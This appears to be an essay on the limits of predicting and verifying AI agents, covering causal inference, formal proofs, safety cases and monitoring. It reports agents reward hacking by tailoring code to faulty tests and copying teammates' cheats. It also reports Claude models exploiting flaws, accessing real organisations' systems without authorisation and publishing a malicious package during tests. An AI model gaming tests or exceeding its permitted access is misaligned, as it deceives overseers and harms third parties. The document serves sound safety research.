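### A tendency measured alone

The discussion so far has mostly treated the agent's own tendencies as fixed, or as changing only with its incentives. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments in which models with fixed weights behaved very differently once they could see other agents' work.

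Each of the 20,111 agents in the experiments received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade tailoring the code to the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Agents could honestly fail the faulty test or report it, or they could cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected. In many of the experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' submissions, usually labelled "accepted" if the code had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it hadn't.

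When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat and 4% among those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. When an AI reviewer had turned down nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison is weaker evidence than the planted records, because neighbours were working on the same problem and some problems may be easier to cheat on. On a second problem, only the planted agents cheated.

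The record seems to have mattered so much partly because it suggested that cheating was allowed. With no teammates' work in view, 30 of 68 agents cheated when told that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. The record also contains a working method, which may be why agents copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected. So the cause is partly information that an agent could get without teammates, and an evaluator could include some of it in a test of a single agent.

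Someone who sees safety as a standing property could say that the model was always disposed to cheat after seeing an approved cheat. That seems right, but a developer still can't predict from the original figure alone how often the model will cheat in use, because that depends on what other agents will have put in the record.

For the purchasing agent, the record might be a shared log in which another department's agent raised its own limit and the software marked the change "approved". Suppose, for illustration, that this record raised the purchasing agent's chance of using a key it had noticed from 0.02 to 0.9. With a key in reach, the agent would then raise the limit with probability 0.45. With the relaxed reviewer, it would end the day with too much computing with probability 0.225, compared with 0.001 at the start.

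Honest agents can also reduce cheating. In one experiment where the record did not label the cheat, a teammate's warning in the team chat cut the number of cheats from 54 of 84 to 18. Warnings worked much less well when the record had marked the cheat as accepted. In that case, 82% of agents cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests.

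A record of cheating doesn't lead every model to misbehave. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* finds that unwanted behaviour seems to have spread between agents in real incidents, but that the agents may already have been inclined towards it.

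## What observed behaviour can settle about new situations

A record of agents working alone, however long, would not have shown Vaid what they would do after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Predicting behaviour in a new situation requires an assumption that connects that situation to earlier ones. A natural assumption is that the agent is rational, meaning that it has a goal and some picture of how the world works, and does whatever it expects to serve the goal best. People often predict one another this way. But the assumption is of limited help to an observer who can only watch.

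### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three layers. The first is about seeing, such as how often patients who took a drug recovered. The second is about doing, such as how many patients would recover if doctors gave everyone the drug. The third is about imagining, such as whether a particular patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. Someone with a complete structural causal model could answer all three kinds of question, but observers rarely have one and must work from data.

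Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove the causal hierarchy theorem: data from a lower layer of the hierarchy almost never settle every question at a higher one. "Almost never" means that a causal model picked at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. The step from seeing to doing has no exceptions, a result that also appears in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021).

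One of their examples uses two fair coins. In the first model, one coin decides whether a patient gets a treatment and the other decides whether the patient recovers, so the treatment has no effect. In the second model, patients get the treatment when the coins match, and those whose first coin lands heads recover whether or not they are treated. The treatment would cure patients whose first coin lands tails and second lands heads, but they never get it because their coins don't match. Both models produce the same records, with a quarter of patients in each combination of treatment and recovery. But if a doctor treated everyone, half would recover in the first model and three quarters in the second.

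An experiment would distinguish these two models, but experiments don't settle counterfactual questions. Suppose half of patients recover with a treatment and half recover without it. The treatment may make no difference to anyone, or half the patients may recover only with it and the other half only without it. A trial that gives each patient one option can't tell which is true.

Causal inference is still possible despite the theorem. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that researchers can often answer higher-layer questions from lower-layer data if they add assumptions, such as which variables influence which. What an observer can infer about an AI system therefore depends on what the observer may assume.

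### Assumptions that favour the observer

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, by Bellot, Richens and Everitt, makes strong assumptions in the observer's favour. It assumes that the system acts as if it had an internal structural causal model, and that it chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to that model. The paper doesn't claim that the network literally contains such a model. The observer sees the system's inputs, its decisions and the resulting utility, and has unlimited data in which every decision occurs at least sometimes.

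They also assume "grounding". A system is grounded in an environment if its internal model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions there:

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d

V stands for all the variables, P_d for the real probabilities when the system takes decision d, and P̂_d for the probabilities in its internal model. The assumption that P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d is plausible for a system that learned by trial and error in the environment. It requires the system to predict the outcomes of its own decisions correctly, but its model of the mechanisms behind those outcomes may still be wrong.

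As long as the environment stays the same, a grounded system is easy to predict. The observer works out which decision has the best results and expects the system to take it.

### Two internal models behind one record

Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, decision 0 and decision 1. Z is the patient's blood pressure, simplified to two levels, and Y is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise. A hidden factor U, which includes fitness and attitudes to health, takes the values 1 to 5 with equal probability. Some new patients also take a second drug that sets Z to 1. The question is which treatment the AI will choose for them.

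The table gives Y for each value of U under two possible internal models, first without intervention and then with Z set to 1.

| U | Normal Z | Normal Y, decision 0 | Normal Y, decision 1 | Model 1, do(Z = 1), decision 0 | Model 1, do(Z = 1), decision 1 | Model 2, do(Z = 1), decision 0 | Model 2, do(Z = 1), decision 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
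| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The two models agree about normal patients, so both fit the record perfectly and the AI is grounded under either. For normal patients, it prefers decision 1, by 0.6 to 0.4. For patients on the second drug, an AI with Model 1 still prefers decision 1, by 0.8 to 0.2, but an AI with Model 2 prefers decision 0, by 0.8 to 0.4. Someone who had watched the AI treat a million normal patients therefore couldn't tell which decision it would make for patients on the second drug.

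The models also agree about patients with U = 1 or U = 4 on the second drug, because their Z was already 1 and setting it to 1 changes nothing. The models disagree about the other three groups, whom nobody has seen with Z = 1.

A casual reader of the records would probably predict decision 1, because every patient with Z = 1 did well on it and only half did well on decision 0. That prediction assumes that patients who have Z = 1 naturally are like patients who have it because of a drug. The AI's internal model may not include that assumption.

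### How far apart the two decisions could be

Bellot and colleagues define the preference gap as one decision's expected utility minus another's, according to the internal model. The range of possible gaps follows from the 40% of patients whose Z is naturally 1.

All of them do well on decision 1, which contributes 0.4 to its expected utility under do(Z = 1). The remaining 60% could contribute anything from 0 to 0.6, so the total is between 0.4 and 1. Only half of the 40% do well on decision 0, so its total is between 0.2 and 0.8. The lowest possible gaps are therefore

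decision 1 minus decision 0: 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4
decision 0 minus decision 1: 0.2 − 1 = −0.8

To rule out decision 0, the observer would have to show that decision 1 is better in every internal model that fits the record, which would require the first number to be above zero. Ruling out decision 1 would require the same of the second number. Neither number is above zero, so the observer can't rule out either decision. Model 2 reaches −0.4, so a better analysis of the same data couldn't raise that bound. The record still helps, because without it both numbers would be −1.

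### When an observer can exclude a decision

The same reasoning gives a general test. Suppose that a change sets Z to z and that the system has no other information about the case. The observer can exclude a decision d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

P_d(z) · E_d[Y | z] > P_d*(z) · E_d*[Y | z] + 1 − P_d*(z)

E_d[Y | z] is the average utility in observed cases where the system took decision d and Z was z. The left side is the worst that d could do after the change, and the right side is the best that d* could do. If no other decision passes this test, d* is the best choice under some internal model that fits everything the observer has seen. When the system has more information about the case, the formula is longer but the comparison is the same.

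For safety, it may be enough for the observer to rule out the dangerous decisions, without predicting exactly what the system will do. Bellot and colleagues call this weak predictability.

In the medical example, suppose a share q of patients had Z = 1 naturally, with the same results as before. The observer could exclude decision 0 if q > 0.5q + 1 − q, that is, if q is more than two thirds.

More generally, the formula implies that if the system's decision doesn't affect Z, an observer can't rule anything out unless the new condition already held in more than half of the observed cases. For example, if keys turned up on one day in twenty, even a perfect record on those days wouldn't rule out that the purchasing agent would use a key.

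There is a reason to be this strict. In the company where keys appear only as traps, the agent may leave them alone because its internal model links keys to watchful reviewers. If it then learned that an engineer had dropped this key by accident, the same goal could lead it to use the key. The test applies to a system that takes the change into account, as the medical AI does when it knows about the second drug. If nothing in the agent's inputs distinguishes a dropped key from a trap, the agent will presumably treat them alike, and its past record is a better guide.

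### Changes that nobody has specified

Sometimes a system can be told only that a new situation will be different. For example, patients at a new hospital may have different blood pressures for unknown reasons. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the system knows that a variable's causes have changed, but not how, an observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the record contains. The preference gap can be anywhere from −1 to 1.

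In the medical example, the record shows each patient's outcome only at the blood pressure they actually had. As far as the observer knows, the change could move every patient to the other level. The AI's internal model could then imply that one treatment always works and the other never does, without contradicting any observation. A developer who says only that real use "will differ from testing" leaves an observer in much the same position.

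Partial information helps a little. Suppose the AI moves to an older population in which 90% of patients have Z = 1, up from 40%. The AI knows the new figure, but nobody knows why it rose. For patients with Z = 1, the gap in favour of decision 1 is at least about −0.55, and the gap in favour of decision 0 is at least −1. The observer still can't exclude either treatment, though these bounds may be looser than necessary.

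### More environments, or known causes

If a change sets several variables at once, it also helps to have observed the system in an environment where someone had already set some of them, provided that the system's internal model predicts correctly there too. Bellot and colleagues show that data from such an environment never loosen the bounds.

For the purchasing agent, the new situation might be a key within reach on a day with no reviewer. If this happens on one ordinary day in a thousand, 99.9% of ordinary days provide no direct evidence about it. If testers put a key in the folder every day and the reviewer is away one day in ten, that share falls to 90%, which is still far too high to exclude anything. The testers could also send the reviewer home, but then they would be creating the situation and observing it directly, so they wouldn't need the theorem.

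We can predict much more if we know about causes. Suppose nothing hidden affected both blood pressure and recovery. Patients who naturally have Z = 1 would then be a fair guide to patients on the second drug. The expected utilities would be 0.5 for decision 0 and 1 for decision 1, so the AI would choose decision 1. Bellot and colleagues study a weaker assumption, that no hidden common causes remain after accounting for another observed variable. This assumption narrows the range but may not settle the choice.

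The assumption has to hold in the AI's internal model as well as in the hospital. Bellot and colleagues suggest telling the AI about the assumption so it can update its model. An observer who relies on this is trusting that the AI believed what it was told.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Real systems aren't perfectly grounded, so Bellot and colleagues let the internal model's probabilities differ from the real ones by up to 0.1 in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event). They sampled many distributions within that distance and found lowest gaps of −0.55 and −0.88, compared with −0.4 and −0.8 under exact grounding. Sampling can miss the worst case, and the formulas give −0.6 and −0.9 if the probabilities for each decision can be wrong by 0.1 independently.

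A system may also fail to notice small differences in utility. In that case, an observer can rule out a decision only if another is better by at least some margin λ.

The assumption that the observer knows the goal is harder to accept. Training may have given the AI a goal that only resembles the one its developers measure. Suppose the AI's own measure agrees in at least 90% of the cases where a patient does well by the developers' measure. The lower bounds then become −0.64 and −0.82. The observer needs this 90% figure only for the original environment, because the bounds already allow for whatever happens to the relationship after the change. But if nobody knows how the two measures are related, both bounds fall to −1 and the record is useless for predicting the choice. People who worry about power-seeking often have hidden goals like this in mind, so for them −1 may be the relevant bound.

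### Fairness and harm in the internal model

An official might also want to know whether a system's decisions are fair according to its own internal model. On one definition, a decision is fair to someone if the result would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group, for example a different sex. Bellot and colleagues apply this definition by asking how much the expected utility would change, according to the internal model, if the person's group were different.

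Observed behaviour provably can't show whether an AI system believes it is fair, in the sense that people would do equally well on average if they had belonged to another group. This question is counterfactual, because each person in the record belongs to only one group. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1 and averages 0.7 for people in the original group. The average difference that the system believes a change of group would make could then be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. The range always has a width of 1 and always includes zero, so an observer can never show that a system believes it is unfair, or that it believes it is even roughly fair. Behaviour does give some bounds under a different definition of fairness, which compares the effects of setting the group to each value while holding everything else fixed.

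Perceived harm, which compares a decision with a default, is easier to bound because the record contains the success rates of both. These rates limit how many people could do well under the default but badly under the other decision.

In the medical example, 60% of patients do well on decision 1 and 40% on decision 0. Take decision 1 as the default. Choosing decision 0 must then harm at least 20% of patients, because at least that many would have done well only on decision 1. It can't harm more than 60%, because the other 40% wouldn't have done well on decision 1. A grounded AI's internal model must be consistent with both bounds. So such an AI couldn't plausibly have "thought" decision 0 was harmless when it chose it, even though the observer doesn't know which patients it took to be at risk.

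### Theorems that capable agents have learned a model

Some of the same researchers have proved results that seem to support the opposite conclusion. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) shows that any agent that does well after a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. If the agent's decisions are optimal, then in almost all environments they determine the model exactly for every variable that affects its utility. If its decisions are slightly worse than optimal, they determine an approximate model whose error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

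Their method finds the points at which an agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose testers tell the medical AI that they will set blood pressure to 1 for a share p of patients and to 0 for the rest, without saying which patients are which. Under Model 1, decision 1 is better by 0.6 when Z is set to 1 and worse by 0.2 when Z is set to 0, so the AI switches from decision 0 to decision 1 when p passes 25%. Under Model 2, the two decisions are equally good when Z is set to 0, so the AI prefers decision 0 for every p above zero. The testers can tell the two models apart by varying p.

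The results don't conflict, because they assume different data. The testers see the AI's decisions after many changes, and Bellot and colleagues' observer lacks that data. Also, "it would do well after any of these changes" is a claim about untried behaviour. An official who already had good reason to believe that claim would know a good deal about what the AI would do, as long as "well" referred to a goal the official understood.

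Richens and Everitt's theorem is also limited to a single decision that doesn't alter the environment its outcome depends on, although they expect the theorem to extend to agents whose actions do. It requires the agent to cope with changes to every relevant variable, but they expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes would still reveal part of a causal model.

Richens and colleagues vary the goals and keep the environment fixed. Their method for recovering a model from an agent's choices worked better in practice than their theorem guarantees. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, their agents failed completely at some goals, which made the theorem's error bound uninformative. The recovered model still had a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer sequences of goals. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial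 Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the theorem to environments that the agent observes only partly.

The theorem guarantees little about rare events. Suppose a transition has probability 0.001 and an agent achieves goals with up to 101 steps, with a failure rate of at most 10% relative to the best possible agent. The bound allows an error of about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. A very capable purchasing agent might therefore have no accurate estimate of how often an unusual failure lets a change get past the reviewer. Agents that optimise only for the immediate result of their next action don't have to learn the environment's transition probabilities.

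An agent also needs less causal knowledge to be competent at many goals than to be competent in many environments. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can achieve every goal in its environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. The medical AI's choice for patients on the second drug depends on that kind of knowledge. So even if the AI excelled at every goal it was given in the original hospital, its choices there might not show how it would treat these patients.

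To predict what a system will do, an observer needs to know its goal as well as its model of the environment. The method of Richens and colleagues recovers how the environment really behaves, to within some error, but the system may act on a model that differs from this. They can recover the system's own model by assuming that it acts consistently with that model.

### Running the program, and reading it

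Bellot and colleagues' bounds all apply to someone who has only a record of behaviour. Customers with a log and regulators with incident reports are often in that position. A developer who wants to know which treatment the medical AI would choose for a patient on the second drug can enter a description of such a patient and read the answer, without having to work out which internal model produced it.

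The causal hierarchy theorem limits what people can infer from data when they don't have the mechanism. As Bareinboim and colleagues note, someone who has the mechanism can compute or simulate the answer to any causal question about it. A program's weights and code are its mechanism, so the theorem is no obstacle to a developer who has them. To answer a counterfactual question, the developer can rerun last Tuesday's session with a key added to the folder. If every other input and random number is the same, the new output is what the agent would have done at that step.

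The developer still has to find the right input, and a description of a patient on the second drug may differ in small ways from that patient's actual file.

Reading the weights might reveal tendencies that no one has triggered yet. Richens and colleagues point out that a network's internal activations determine its policy, so access to them is at least as informative as access to the policy. A probe of those activations might find knowledge that a system fails to use because it plans badly, and their method could miss that knowledge. But researchers have to fit a probe to each system and may have to retrain it after an update, and it can be unclear whether the knowledge was in the system or in the probe. Their method only needs to run the policy on new goals, so outsiders could use it on a system whose weights are private.

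The developer can mostly only watch the reviewer and the provider's software, so for outcome claims the developer is often in the same position as the observer. Two descriptions of the company could fit all its records equally well and still differ on whether the reviewer would catch a raised limit.

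## How much trust moves to the world model

A verifier could prove the purchasing agent safe under one of those two descriptions, but the company would still have to find out whether that description was the true one. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that after proving something relative to a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent that effort on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't happen.

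Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and maintained a software-testing library that about a million developers use. The objection starts by distinguishing between the properties people want, the specification, the program and reality. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification captures what people wanted or that reality behaves as the specification assumes.

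Andrew Dickson, another critic, argued in 2024 that proofs work on systems of symbols with complete rules. Physics, chemistry and biology don't have complete rules in a form a prover could use, and nobody can model social systems that precisely either. Even with good rules, a prover would need very detailed data about the starting conditions.

One of Dickson's examples is the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the computer's software wouldn't make it fail. The proof didn't cover the landing or a short circuit in the computer. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, eliminating every software failure would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

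### Replies from advocates

Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, replies that a sound over-approximation is enough for a guarantee. Ammann and Dickson disagree about how widely this applies in biology. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Ammann would instead compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it into a cell. Because this check is an over-approximation, it would also reject some useful gene therapies. It seems a good answer for infection, but Dickson points out that genetic material can do harm in other ways, so a virus that cannot enter a human cell is not necessarily harmless.

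Steve Omohundro, who worked on the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, had earlier proposed with Max Tegmark that machines that make DNA should come with safety proofs. Hatfield-Dodds says this would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replies that a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and the machine would provably make only those, so it wouldn't have to work out what is safe.

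Omohundro's version replaces an outcome claim with an action claim. The proof covers what the machine makes, and the board becomes responsible for the biology. This is an improvement because the board can leave out any sequence it doesn't understand. But if the board lists a harmful sequence by mistake, the machine will make it and the proof will still be correct.

### Modelling people

The replies are less convincing when safety depends on what people do. Ammann wants the approach to contain AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology. Critics ask what a sound over-approximation of human psychology would look like, and Hatfield-Dodds doesn't believe anyone can build a useful one for settings like this.

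Suppose the purchasing agent can send messages to engineers. In a sound but crude model, anyone who reads a message might do anything their account permits. If an engineer's account can change the spending limit, no plan that includes a message to that engineer will pass, so the agent can't ask which job is urgent. The company can fix this by removing the engineers' ability to change the limit. The crude model is then good enough, and the agent can write to them freely.

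This fits Omohundro's advice to design systems that people can verify, rather than trying to verify existing ones. But some managers must be able to change the limit, so the company needs an assumption about what a message could persuade them to do. Nobody knows how to write an assumption that is both safe and useful.

A series of ordinary orders might also trigger an unknown bug in other people's software, such as the provider's billing system. To prove that the agent never triggers such a bug, the checker would need the provider's code or a reliable description of it.

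### What a one-in-a-million bound is worth

Suppose a proof shows that the agent overspends with probability at most one in a million if the world model is adequate, and the company is 95% confident that it is. The proof gives no bound for the other 5%, so in the worst case the agent certainly fails there:

0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.05

The overall bound is about one in twenty, and it would stay about the same even if the verifier improved the proof's bound to one in a billion.

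A wrong model doesn't always lead to failure. If the agent overspends in only 1% of the cases where the model is inadequate, the total falls to about 0.0005, which is still 500 times the figure in the proof. The company would also need evidence for that 1%, which the proof can't provide.

Engineers who write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, face the same problem with every premise. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) combines confidence in the premises much as Bensalem and colleagues combine their three layers, by multiplying the confidences or adding up the doubts. With 25 premises at 0.95 each, multiplication gives about 0.28. The doubts add up to 1.25, which is more than 1, so this method guarantees no confidence. Multiplication is less pessimistic, but it requires the doubts to be unrelated, and one careless modeller could easily get several premises wrong.

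*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) works backwards from a target confidence to the probability each premise needs. If the target is 95% and one premise has a probability of 0.95, every other premise has to be certain. Five equally probable premises would each need a probability of about 0.99. Such a figure seems hard to justify for a claim about what reviewers will do next year.

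### Small errors over many steps

A model can also be slightly wrong everywhere. Suppose that at each step, whatever has happened so far, the model's probability for any event differs from the real one by at most e. We can then pair the model's next step with the real one so that they agree with probability at least 1 − e. Over n steps, they agree throughout with probability at least

(1 − e)^n

A plan that is certain to be safe in the model is therefore safe in reality with at least this probability. For e = 0.001, the guaranteed probability is about 0.90 after 100 steps and 0.37 after 1,000. To keep it at 0.999 over 1,000 steps, e would have to be about one in a million.

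These are worst cases, and most small errors are probably harmless. A model whose forecasts of how long each computing job will take are slightly off may never lead to overspending. But the company can't rely on this unless it knows which errors matter.

The company could let approval expire, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, say after 100 steps, and start the next calculation from what actually happened. Expiry alone doesn't remove the problem, because ten approvals in a row still give 0.90^10, or about 0.37 if the 0.90 is left unrounded. To do better, the company has to use the pauses to correct the model or undo damage.

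The limit e also has to hold for whichever plan the agent chooses, and testing the model on ordinary days doesn't show that it will. Suppose the model wrongly passes one plan out of 1,000. An agent choosing at random would pick that plan 0.1% of the time. But if the same mistake makes the plan look like the cheapest way to get computing, an agent that searches for the cheapest plan will always choose it.

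### What the company has to trust

A company that accepts a proof about the purchasing agent is relying on at least five things:

- The variables include everything that matters, such as a message that nobody checks the account.
- The equations describe how those variables really affect one another, including on days unlike any in the records.
- Other agents stay within the behaviour that the model allows them, even after they have adapted to the purchasing agent.
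- The symbols match the right things. If C = 0 means "no key in the shared folder", a key in an email makes the proof irrelevant.
- The agent in use is the agent that the verifier checked.

The last item may be hard to check. Dickson asks how the owner of a DNA machine could know that its circuits match those in the proof and have no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet has even less to inspect. The purchasing agent's developer could publish a fingerprint (a short code computed from the file) of the verified weights, and the company could compare it with the fingerprint of the weights in use. But the company would then be trusting the computer that reports the second fingerprint.

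In a 2026 thesis, Ammann accepts that outsiders need good reason to believe that a proof concerns the system in front of them. Ammann names several fields that could help, including supply-chain security and zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Ammann also states that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, so people need better tools for auditing them. The critics agree that trust will move there, but they and Ammann disagree about whether people can audit the specifications and assumptions well enough.

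The specification may have gaps that no audit can close. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues from information theory that any specification of an ambiguous outside concept such as "harm" must be incomplete. Young's alternative is physically enforced limits that hold whatever state the software is in. For example, the company could run the purchasing agent's jobs on a fixed set of its own machines. The agent could then never use more computing than those machines provide, however careless the reviewer was, but it could still copy passwords.

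### A weak checker and a strong prover

In an interactive proof, a weak checker questions a strong prover and accepts the claim only if the answers are right.

A standard example uses two network diagrams, each a set of labelled points joined by lines. The prover claims that no relabelling of the points would turn one into the other. The checker secretly picks one diagram at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the claim is true, a strong enough prover can always tell. If it is false, the prover can only guess, and will be wrong half the time. The probability that a false claim survives 20 rounds is 1/2^20, less than one in a million.

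This limit on false claims, called soundness, covers only the claim about the diagrams. Suppose the diagrams are meant to show the wiring of two data centres, but one is wrong. The prover could answer correctly in all 20 rounds even though the data centres have identical wiring.

The danger is greatest when the same AI system writes the company's world model and proves a plan safe under it. By mistake or on purpose, the system could leave out the message that nobody checks the account, and every step of the proof would still be valid. As with an empty contract, the assumptions would already have excluded the bad case. The company can reduce this risk by having people or a different AI system write the model, though two AI systems with similar training may overlook the same things.

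Ammann proposes further restricting an untrusted AI system by requiring a proof that its solution is the only correct one. The system can then either give that solution or decline to answer, so it can't hide a message in its choice among several acceptable solutions. The restriction works only if someone else has already written the problem correctly.

### Bugs in verified software

Software gives some evidence about where the remaining errors are. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems in which several computers keep shared data consistent. All three, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, had machine-checked proofs. By reading the code and testing it, the researchers found 16 bugs:

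| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Layer connecting verified code to the operating system and network | 11 | A server crashed when a client's request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept incorrect programs |
| Specification | 2 | It didn't ensure that the system would carry out a repeated request only once |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

Many of the bugs came from a false assumption about the code's surroundings. Chapar's verified code depended on a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. If an update was lost on its way to a server, that server's clients would never see it.

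The last row of the table is good news for formal verification. The researchers looked specifically for errors in the protocols over more than eight months and found none, whereas mature systems without proofs have many known bugs of that kind. The connecting parts that contained the bugs were small, typically a few hundred lines, so developers can test them thoroughly. The researchers built a testing toolkit that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

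The study looked at only three research prototypes and didn't look at bugs in the operating system or hardware. But it suggests that proofs work well on what they cover, and that people should focus their testing on the parts that connect verified code to everything else. In the purchasing example, those parts include the people who answer the agent's messages, who are much harder to test than a few hundred lines of code.

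*What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the proofs for seL4, a verified microkernel (the small core of an operating system). The proofs assume that about 340 lines of low-level code for one type of processor are correct, that about 1,200 lines of start-up code have worked correctly, and that nobody has tampered with the hardware. The developers argue that such a short list is a strength because reviewers can concentrate on it instead of reading many thousands of lines of code.

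The developers also know that one of the assumptions is false. The proof that secrets don't leak assumes that the hardware model includes every relevant channel through which information can escape, but the model leaves some out, such as the timing of operations. The proof is still valid for the channels in the model. A customer who read only "secrets do not leak" would expect more protection than the developers have proved.

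The customer has to keep some of the assumptions true. Certain devices can write directly to memory and could overwrite the kernel, so the proof holds only if the machine has no such devices or if someone has verified the software that controls them. A company that later adds one with unverified software may lose the guarantee without noticing.

### Tests that reached real websites

People who run evaluations also make assumptions about the surroundings, often that nothing outside the test will change. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases where this was false. During evaluations and internal use, Anthropic's model Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, among other things. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies.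 Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). When an assumption about the environment turns out to be false, people can correct their description of the environment or change the environment to fit it. Changing the environment is often easier, but cutting off web access makes the tests less like real use.

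In a separate set of incidents, the instructions contained the false assumption. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. The internet was actually available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the test environment, and neither company knew about the open connection until Anthropic investigated. Three Claude models, asked to break into fictional targets, gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. This happened in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed.

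The false assumption explains only part of what happened. In a follow-up assessment, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, so some of the runs might have ended sooner if Claude had weighed that evidence better, even with the same mistake in the set-up.

### Monitoring with a fallback

An operator can look for false assumptions while a system is running, using the monitor and simpler backup controller that Dalrymple and colleagues propose. Ammann describes a version that also shortens the proof. Before each step, a checker tests whether the backup controller could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If it couldn't, the backup takes over immediately. The checker needs to look only a step or two ahead, so it never has to prove that the main controller's whole plan is safe.

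Suppose the purchasing agent has 21 machine-hours of computing left and proposes to run 20 machines at once. The backup controller switches every machine off, which takes half an hour, and the checker runs every half hour. At the first check, running for half an hour would use 10 machine-hours and switching off would use another 10, so the checker allows the machines to run. Half an hour later, 11 machine-hours are left. Running for another half hour and then switching off would use 20, so the backup controller takes over immediately. The total used is 20 machine-hours, within the limit of 21.

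This calculation depends on the half-hour figure. If switching the machines off really takes an hour, the agent uses 30 hours of computing and exceeds its allowance by 9 hours. With the fallback, the company needs to know less about the agent, but it still needs an accurate estimate of how long the provider takes to switch the machines off.

Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but points out that it would be pointless if the proof were really a guarantee. That is a fair complaint about the word "guarantee". Having both still makes sense, because the proof depends on the model and a monitor tests part of the model. If the monitor catches nine in ten of the failures that a wrong model would cause, the bound falls from 0.05 to about 0.005, which is still 5,000 times the one in a million that the proof gave.

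Some errors take a long time to show up. Suppose the model assumes that reviewers catch 90% of unauthorized changes, but they now catch only 50%. Even if a key is in reach every day, the agent raises the limit with probability 0.01 per day, so the monitor waits 100 days on average for its first observation. A single miss is weak evidence of an error, because the model already predicts one miss in ten. The company could learn faster by making, say, 20 unauthorized changes itself, since reviewers would miss about ten of them instead of the two the model predicts.

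Other errors are found quickly, but still too late to prevent harm. In one of the July incidents, Claude published a malicious software package on a public site. The site's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. Copying a password would be a similar error for the purchasing agent, since switching the agent off afterwards wouldn't make the password secret again.

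Actions like these have to be stopped before they happen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. This avoids the delay, but only for actions that the program recognizes as dangerous. It would probably not block a harmless-looking message that will persuade an engineer to share a key.

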